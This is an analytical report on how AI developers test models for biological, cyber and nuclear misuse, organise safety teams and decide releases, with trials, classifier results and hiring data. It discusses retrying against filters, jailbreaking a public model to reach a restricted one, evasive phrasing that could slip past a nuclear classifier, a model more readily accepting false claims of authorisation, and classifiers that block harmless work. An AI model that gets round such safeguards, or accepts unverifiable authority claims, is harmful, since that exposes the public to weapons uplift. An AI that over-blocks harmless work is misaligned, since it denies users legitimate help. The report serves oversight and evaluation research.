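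The choice of control group can also change what a trial measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial by Reflection, another AI developer. Reflection gave one group of novices its new model, Beam, and the other group Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can download. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its top score was lower.

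Beam probably adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps.

### The laboratory trial

Until 2026, published laboratory trials had been tiny. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the model had little room to help.

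Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report by far the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

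Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

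Those percentages represent four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical, and two more would have put AI ahead. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point about one or two lucky participants. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

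The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Its direct estimate for the core sequence of three tasks is only 1.32, so multiplying 1.4 across those tasks, which gives nearly a threefold gain, would overstate the effect. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

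Other results also suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

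This trial does not show that AI models are safe. Nine completions are too few to rule out a doubling, and the models tested date from mid-2025. The best models now available do better on many of the desk tests, and nobody can infer from this trial how a beginner would do with them. The participants also had only eight weeks and could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, limits that a determined attacker would not face.

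The interval around the 1.4 estimate includes the possibility of no effect, so it would also be wrong to cite the estimate as evidence of danger. The participants were given a working laboratory and supplies for free, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, so a 5% success rate in this study does not mean that one novice in 20 could make a virus at home. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk".

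### Is the obstacle information or skill?

People who doubt the companies' warnings usually say that a lack of information was never the main obstacle to making a weapon. It also takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. If they are right, a better chatbot would give a beginner little help.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence for this view. The participants had a laboratory and models that could outscore virologists on an exam, yet 73 of the 77 failed. If beginners lacked only information, far more of them should have succeeded.

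*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives the best reply, drawing on the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the same trial's DNA assembly task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans work with RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task. It looked as though most people knew what to do but could not do it.

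But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the failures to bad advice from the models, and say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

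This considerably weakens the sceptics' best evidence but doesn't reverse it. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed. The 29 were also probably more careful or more able than the others, so correcting everyone's plan might not raise the whole group's success rate to 41%.

The cell culture result is a problem for the sceptics too. The researchers expected this task to depend most on hands-on skill, because it involves keeping things sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group managed it. People in this trial did better than expected at this task but badly at one that depended on correct information.

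*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but says that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. As evidence that the basics are easy, it cites the many students who learn them, including the 7,500 who enter an annual competition in engineering biology.

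Most of those students have teachers, though, and a lone attacker would not. The disagreement depends on another of their claims, that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. If it does, inexperience would delay an attacker by a few months. If things usually go wrong in ways that nobody has written down, inexperience could stop the attacker altogether. Researchers can't settle this in public without describing the route.

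Machines may take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had an AI model write the instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three attempts worked after the researchers showed the model its programming errors and let it fix them. This still requires the robot and supplies, so it would help someone with access to a good laboratory much more than someone working at home.

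None of these trials tested whether a novice could obtain dangerous materials. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard kits have made this easier. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* relays the view of experts consulted by the Guardian, who say that the biological materials remain hard to obtain. They consider organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff the more immediate risk. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the existing expertise of such organisations but does not remove the need for it.

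Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help show whether bad advice or lack of skill was the main problem. Many more people should now finish if it was bad advice, but the results should be much the same if it was skill. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Simulated cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models "capture the flag" tasks, in which they must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

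Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack combines many. So AISI built a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

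In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least three more than one time in ten. The second range is better evidence of improvement, since earlier models had never completed it.

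A success rate of three in ten is also more worrying when an attacker can retry. Five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. Each failed attempt in biology could take weeks and require new materials, while a failed cyberattack uses mostly computing time.

A range has no control group, so strictly speaking it measures what the model can do rather than uplift. The difference hardly matters when the model carries out all 32 steps itself, because someone who could not do any of them would get the whole attack.

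The weak point is the assumption that nobody notices the attack. Real companies may have staff who spot an intruder and shut the attack down, and a result from a range applies only to networks defended about as well as the simulated one. A member of the public would also have to get past the model's safeguards. The working attacks that led OpenAI to call Astra Critical are more direct evidence, because a hardened browser is the kind of target a real attacker would face.

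The ranges, like the exams, are becoming too easy for the newest models. The Decoder reports that the latest models have saturated AISI's test environment, so it can no longer distinguish between strong models. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's own cyber tests and had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

### Who has checked

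AISI's range results are the strongest evidence here because a government body built the test, ran it and published the scores for models from two competing companies.

The researchers who ran the laboratory trial registered their main analysis before they began, and outsiders who later reviewed the records found a serious problem with one of the counts. The trial had some ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, funded it together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design.

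Anthropic's biological results require much more trust in the company. It says it ran most of the evaluations of its September models in-house. SecureBio and others helped design the virology tests, Deloitte graded the 2025 plans, and independent experts graded the crop exercise. But Anthropic chooses the tests, decides what score counts as notable and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Readers can't check the grading of the plans, because publishing a good plan for acquiring a weapon would be dangerous. Reflection's trial has the same limitation.

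Governments can see more than the public can, and Anthropic says it has worked with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on testing before release. Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies pay the full amount, two thirds of the lab's money will come from developers whose models it may need to examine.

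## Which teams do the work, and who decides on a release?

Specialist teams at frontier AI companies measure how dangerous a new model is and build its protections. Senior executives then decide whether to release it, usually on the advice of an internal committee or a designated officer.

Companies first model threats and test capabilities, then set usage rules and build safeguards, and then decide whether to release. After release, they enforce the rules and investigate misuse. These steps overlap because companies reuse earlier work. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had built for Fable 5.

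| Work | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models and capability tests | Frontier Red Team, and the Dangerous Asymmetric Harms group within Safeguards | Preparedness, within Safety Systems | Frontier Safety, a group within the AGI safety team | AI Red Team |
| Usage rules and safeguards | Policy and Safeguards teams | Safety Systems, including Preparedness | Google DeepMind with Google's trust and safety teams | Office of Responsible AI, with product teams |
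| Release decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety councils at Google DeepMind and Google | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Investigation of misuse | Threat intelligence team | Intelligence and Investigations team | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Microsoft Threat Intelligence and the Digital Crimes Unit |

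Companies reorganise often, so the dates matter. Most of the Anthropic column describes the company in mid-2025, and its entry on release decisions is based on the policy Anthropic used until February 2026. The OpenAI column describes the Preparedness team as of July and August 2026, but the rest of that column and the Google DeepMind and Microsoft columns date from 2024 and 2025.

Google and Microsoft had security investigators long before they had chatbots, and those investigators now also work on AI misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had to build their investigation teams from scratch.

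### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, a job advertisement online in July 2026, describes the first step. The modeler works in Preparedness, a safety research team that deals with extreme harms and maintains the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wants threat models for every area of misuse and names biology, cyberattacks and attack planning as examples. The company has no capability threshold for attack planning, so the modeler has to consider more dangers than its published thresholds cover.

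The modeler also checks that the company's tests match the threat models. Suppose that, according to the threat model for a pathogen, beginners usually get stuck when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. A test made of textbook questions would then measure the wrong step, and the modeler has to ask the testers for something closer to troubleshooting.

The modeler's third task is to estimate, with the company's biology and cyber leads, how much risk remains after safeguards. The estimate depends on how well the filter works, how quickly the enforcement team acts, and how easily a banned person can open another account. For example, if a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. If the company bans the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 14%.

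OpenAI also expects the modeler to explain to colleagues when and why an expensive safeguard is necessary. The same person models loss of control and self-improvement by AI systems, which involve no malicious user. This broad role lets one person compare dangers that specialists would otherwise rank separately, each favouring their own field. But nobody is an expert in viruses, hacking and AI alignment all at once, so the comparisons are only as good as what the specialists tell the modeler.

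OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, a copy of a job advertisement from August 2026, describes a researcher responsible for the scientific validity of capability tests. Despite the job title, the work also covers cyber and other frontier risks. The researcher builds sets of test questions, decides how to grade the answers and proposes what score should count as crossing a threshold. They also maintain older tests, which can become too easy or stop working without anyone noticing.

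The results go into capability reports and system cards, which OpenAI says its leadership must be able to trust during "high-stakes launches". Executives can reject a recommendation, but they mostly have to rely on the testers for the facts, which gives the testers some power over the decision.

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team studies what advanced models mean for national security. The company's July 2025 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, describes another group, Dangerous Asymmetric Harms, within the Safeguards team. The name presumably refers to technologies with which a few people could hurt a great many. The group covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, and other advanced technologies that could pose similar dangers. It writes threat models, sets policy boundaries, builds classifiers and runs training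 experiments. It also tests uplift with government laboratories and national security agencies.

Both companies therefore have teams that measure a danger and work on the defence against it. This saves time, because someone who knows how an attack would work can write a test for it and design a filter. The drawback is that the same people may judge their own work, and a team that has spent months on a classifier has some incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is small.

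Outside testers can partly correct for this. Anthropic says external evaluators test versions of a model with and without its training to refuse harmful requests. It says their findings contribute to the launch decision, but Anthropic still makes that decision.

Usage rules connect the threat models to the safeguards. A threat model might list help with weapon design as dangerous, but someone still has to decide whether a student may ask how enrichment works or a journalist may ask about a country's arsenal. If the rule is vague, the engineers who build the classifier will end up making policy through the examples they choose.

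### Who recommends and who decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then advises on whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

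Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in October 2024. Under the policy in force until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards met the required standard, and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The current policy requires approval from the board and the Trust only for certain Risk Reports.

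Google DeepMind spreads the decision more widely. Under its February 2025 framework, the company's response plan for a dangerous capability would go to "appropriate" governance bodies. The examples given were two councils within Google DeepMind, one for AGI safety and one for responsibility and safety, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which of them would make the final decision, so an outsider could not tell who would be responsible for a bad release.

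Microsoft's February 2025 framework requires staff to argue that they have reduced the risk enough and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates then accept or reject the argument.

None of these four arrangements gives a specialist in weapons or cyberattacks a veto. A reasonable argument for this is that a biologist sees a model's danger much more clearly than its benefits to medicine, and somebody has to weigh the two. But the people who weigh them also answer for the company's revenue and competitive position, so they have a strong reason to think a model is ready.

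Safety teams also work to a schedule. Anthropic's account of its decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 includes a section on the integrity of its evaluations under time pressure. Deadlines probably do more harm than outright disregard for the rules, because an executive has to take responsibility for overruling the safety staff but may never hear about a test that nobody had time to finish.

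### How OpenAI released Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability. It confirmed the capability on 1 September. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access over the following days.

OpenAI released the model two days after declaring it Critical, which the Preparedness Framework allows if the safeguards are strong enough. The company had been strengthening its controls since at least early August, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

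In a case like this, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether Astra can break into a hardened browser and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The first is close to a yes-or-no question. The second depends on how hard attackers will try and what they will think of, which nobody can fully test in advance, so OpenAI could be right about Astra's capability and still be wrong about the safeguards.

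Outsiders also can't check how the process worked unless OpenAI publishes the group's advice. The group may have recommended the release without reservations, attached conditions or even opposed it, since the framework lets the chief executive go ahead anyway.

### One model, released as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic has dealt with the same problem by releasing one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only a restricted release in April 2026, then released its next model in June as both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, selected partners got Mythos 5 through a programme called Project Glasswing, while subscribers got Fable 5, which had extra precautions.

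A company's internal process decides what it is willing to release, but a government can overrule that decision. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, so the first attempt at release lasted three days.

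In September Anthropic repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two models have identical weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but it blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes the biological safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September it planned to do the same for cybersecurity through a second programme.

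A third route is Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan software for flaws and suggest repairs. Every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it. It gives them access to the stronger model's abilities only for this defensive task, and a person reviews the suggested repairs.

Splitting the release lets Anthropic give a vaccine laboratory help that it would not give an anonymous user. But Fable, the public version, has the same knowledge as Mythos, the restricted one. Anyone who finds a reliable way round Fable's filters, known as a jailbreak, has something close to Mythos without the vetting. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

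The filters matter more because the model had become slightly worse at refusing. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with single harmful requests, it gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept a user's unverifiable claim to be authorised. Neither change is alarming on its own.

Anthropic has chosen for now to let Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless work. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company did loosen one rule and now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

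Anthropic also says it is uncertain about its judgment that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed for a new weapon, but it went ahead without strengthening Fable's biological safeguards. A mistake would probably change little for most users, because the existing filters apply to them anyway. It would matter more for the vetted groups, because CB-2 concerns people such as trained biologists with relaxed safeguards.

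### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that if it became able to build models faster than it could make them safe under its own rules, it would pause training or delay release until the protections caught up.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Section 2*, the new policy also puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. When a model is significantly more capable than the last, Anthropic has to discuss how the new model affects the previous Risk Report.

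Suppose Anthropic's safeguards for a new model are six months late. Under its old promise, Anthropic would wait regardless of what its rivals were doing. Under the new policy, it might still wait if its nearest rival were a year behind, but it could continue if that rival were only a few weeks behind.

The second case looks far more common. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. If the leading companies stay this close, the condition for a pause will rarely apply.

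Anthropic defends the new rule by arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but the old promise was valuable mainly because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. A company with a long lead has room to wait and might do so without any written policy. Under the new rule, two companies in a close race can also each cite the other as the reason to continue.

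Under the rewrite, Anthropic can still pause, but executives decide whether to do so after weighing the competition. An employee who thinks the safeguards aren't ready can no longer simply point to the rule, and now has to persuade the executives about the competition as well as the danger.

### After release

Enforcement analysts pass a case to investigators when one conversation isn't enough to judge it, for example when several accounts may belong to the same group. The two jobs need different people, since an analyst has to make many quick and consistent decisions while an investigator may spend weeks on one suspect.

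These teams should also report what they learn to the people who write threat models. If analysts keep seeing attempts that nobody predicted, the threat model is out of date, and so are the tests based on it.

### Nuclear weapons, from first test to flagged conversation

Anthropic's nuclear work went through most of these stages. A private company has trouble even starting this work, because much of the information its testers would need to recognise is secret. So in April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile.

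NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic's public account of the partnership does not include the results.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. The Policy and Safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier.

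Anthropic and the NNSA could not show each other their best test material, because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. They repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

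In the published test, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion.

That conclusion is too strong for the published figures. All the classifier's mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

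Even a low false-positive rate matters when nearly all conversations are innocent. Suppose ten conversations in a million are harmful, and the classifier catches nine or ten of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. An analyst would see about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly a hundred for every real case.

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of real traffic, and it produced some false alarms. When news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events. This extra step is probably essential because real cases must be rare.

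The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. These catches are better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, because nobody wrote the red teamers' conversations to test this classifier. But the red teamers' prompts were deliberately suspicious. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains the tool's purpose with the example of a scientist asking about reactors and a spy looking for weapons secrets. A competent spy would try to sound like the scientist, and none of the published figures measure how often the classifier would detect this.

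In July 2025, Anthropic advertised for its own nuclear specialist to do this kind of work. The specialist would build classifiers that separate civilian programmes from weapons development, measure how much a model would help with nuclear tasks, and contribute to risk assessments that inform release decisions. Some of the other duties, such as detecting nuclear material from sensor data and tracing proliferation networks, have little to do with what people type into a chatbot and look more like the work of a national laboratory.

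The public record on nuclear risk is weakest at the release decision. Anthropic's current policy has no nuclear threshold, so outsiders don't know what nuclear finding would lead it to hold back a model. The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gave its conclusions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, but the equivalent heading in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers only chemical and biological risks. Anthropic may still be assessing nuclear risk internally, since it has specialists for it.

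### Is the nuclear classifier security theatre?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the whole effort is misconceived. In the institute's summary, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

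In its published case for the classifier, Anthropic says it went to the NNSA because a company without access to classified information can't easily judge when a model's help becomes dangerous. A model trained only on public material still has knowledge that matters for weapons, since reactors and bombs rely on the same physics. It might also help someone without revealing any secret, by putting scattered public facts together or finding a mistake in a calculation.

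A classifier can also be useful when the model's answers are worthless, because it can alert Anthropic to dangerous requests. If someone seriously asks Claude for help with a bomb, the request is evidence about that person, and investigators may want to know about it. Khlaaf's objection addresses only the classifier's role in withholding dangerous knowledge, which Claude may not have.

But Khlaaf is right about the larger promise. The published figures measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not whether Claude would help anyone build a nuclear weapon without it. Fissile material is also very hard to get, so the classifier probably removes little danger. The NNSA's red teaming could provide more evidence of what Claude can tell users about nuclear weapons, but without published results, neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can prove to the public whether Claude would help someone build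 one.

### The dispute with the US government

In a separate dispute with the government in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can prevent military suppliers from working with it.

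The order applied to the NNSA because the agency is part of the Department of Energy. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson saying the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Agencies had six months to phase the technology out.

The government had made the designation under two separate laws, and courts have since ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. At the end of September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk in the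 meantime.

It is unclear whether the nuclear partnership with the NNSA has continued. The classifier could keep running without the agency, because it operates on Anthropic's own systems and the NNSA has already shared its list. But nobody at Anthropic could fully replace the agency's testers when new models need testing. Anthropic can hire people who have worked with nuclear secrets, but they can't use classified information there without the government's permission. The company's newest models are also far more capable than the Claude 3 and 3.5 versions that shaped the original list.

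## Whom do the companies hire, and what do the job advertisements show?

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise for chemists, nuclear specialists, biosecurity experts and people who know how to hack, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $460,000. Some of the most alarmingly titled posts require less knowledge of weapons than a reader might expect, because the daily work is reading users' conversations or building tests. The press reported on this hiring in March and July 2026.

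### The chemical weapons post

In March the BBC reported that Anthropic was looking for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives, and that OpenAI was advertising a post on biological and chemical risks. Semafor relayed the story on 17 March in *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), a headline that was premature if Anthropic had not yet filled the post.

Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026, copy from 28 April) advertises a job that pays $245,000 to $285,000. The manager tests what Claude knows about chemical weapons and explosives, writes threat models, reviews users' traffic, helps engineers build detection systems and responds to dangerous requests. Anthropic would like candidates to have a PhD in chemistry or a related field, at least five to eight years of work in defence against such weapons, and some knowledge of "dirty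 bombs", which use explosives to spread radioactive material.

A company with many weapons chemists would probably split these duties among them, so the breadth of the job suggests that Anthropic had few.

OpenAI's post was quite different from Anthropic's, though Semafor called them similar. OpenAI wanted a researcher to build and maintain tests of its models. It lists a background in machine-learning engineering and red teaming, and doesn't mention a degree in biology or chemistry. OpenAI's *Model Policy, Chemical & Biological Risk* post, which pays $207,000 to $295,000 plus equity, is a closer match to Anthropic's.

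This also explains most of the apparent gap in pay. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, compared a top salary of $455,000 for a research engineer at OpenAI with $285,000 for a policy specialist at Anthropic. The two companies' policy posts pay about the same.

The $455,000 figure is uncertain. In January, OpenAI advertised what seems to be the same research post under a vaguer title, *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), at up to $460,000. The BBC reported $455,000 in March, and Axios reported $445,000 in July. A copy online in August, by then closed to applicants, again listed $460,000, though job boards often keep old copies. The Jerusalem Post gives the amount in pounds first, so a currency conversion may account for some of the difference.

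### The 32 openings

In July Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people who would stop users from building weapons, with pay in the mid-to-upper $200,000s. But the subjects Axios listed include financial scams and cybercrime, so probably not all 32 jobs concerned catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic was also hiring people to deal with ordinary abuse at the same time. Its July advertisements included *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026). A company with many millions of users would need people for that work even if no chatbot could help anyone make a weapon. By September, Anthropic was also advertising for an analyst of conventional weapons.

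The job advertisement that Axios quoted was Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026). The analyst reads real conversations and quickly decides whether a user is doing harmless research or trying to cause harm. The analyst also runs the monitoring for radiological and nuclear harms, improves the automated systems and takes turns on call.

Applicants need experience of content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform, plus either a degree in physics or a nuclear field or comparable work experience. Anthropic prefers, but does not require, expertise in nuclear defence or non-proliferation. This is sensible because most flagged conversations are probably innocent, and an experienced reactor designer might be bad at separating them from the dangerous ones.

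The most senior of these jobs is managing investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026) lists pay of $375,000 to $455,000. The manager would hire specialists, lead the hardest investigations and deal with government agencies. Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* calls for deep expertise in chemical defence or biodefence, and Anthropic has offered $230,000 to $290,000 for the role.

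Anthropic describes the manager's area as "an emerging function" that needs to become a rigorous programme. The advertisement appeared 14 months after the company first applied its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, so its investigative work seems to have developed later than its filters. The wording may exaggerate this lag, since the chance to build something new appeals to ambitious managers.

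### Pay and background

| Role | Company | Date | Annual pay | Background the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | Anthropic | March–April 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | PhD in chemistry or a related field; 5–8 or more years in weapons defence |
| Enforcement analyst, radiological and nuclear | Anthropic | July 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | Physics or nuclear degree, or similar experience; content moderation |
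| Enforcement analyst, cyber | Anthropic | July 2026 | $285,000–$330,000 | Knowledge of hacking techniques; reviewing abuse in large volumes |
| Threat intelligence manager, CBRN-E | Anthropic | July 2026 | $375,000–$455,000 | Deep expertise in a CBRN-E field; leading investigators or analysts |
| Nuclear research scientist | Anthropic | July 2025 | $315,000–$340,000 | Nuclear expertise combined with machine learning |
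| Threat modeler | OpenAI | July 2026 | $325,000 plus equity | Threat modelling or risk analysis; knowledge of AI alignment research |
| Researcher, biological and chemical risks | OpenAI | January–August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 or $310,000–$460,000, plus equity | Machine-learning engineering; red teaming |

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), pay for the cyber analyst starts at $285,000, the top of the nuclear analyst's range. The salaries don't match the size of the danger, because a nuclear weapon could kill more people than most cyberattacks, and Amodei worries most about biology. Competition for staff probably explains the difference. Banks, software companies and governments all want people who understand hacking, while few employers want a radiochemist with experience in content moderation.

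Companies also pay more for knowledge of weapons when it is combined with another skill. The nuclear scientist who can train models earns at least $30,000 more than the best-paid nuclear analyst. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that this combination was rare, and asked applicants not to rule themselves out if they lacked some of it.

OpenAI places some of its weapons expertise outside the Preparedness team, which builds the capability tests. Its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* works in Intelligence and Investigations, leads attempts to make the models give dangerous biological help, and manages a "bio bounty" programme that brings in outside researchers. The job requires at least eight years of CBRN experience. OpenAI therefore isn't relying only on software engineers for its work on biological weapons, though the researcher's post alone might suggest that it is.

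### What an advertisement can prove

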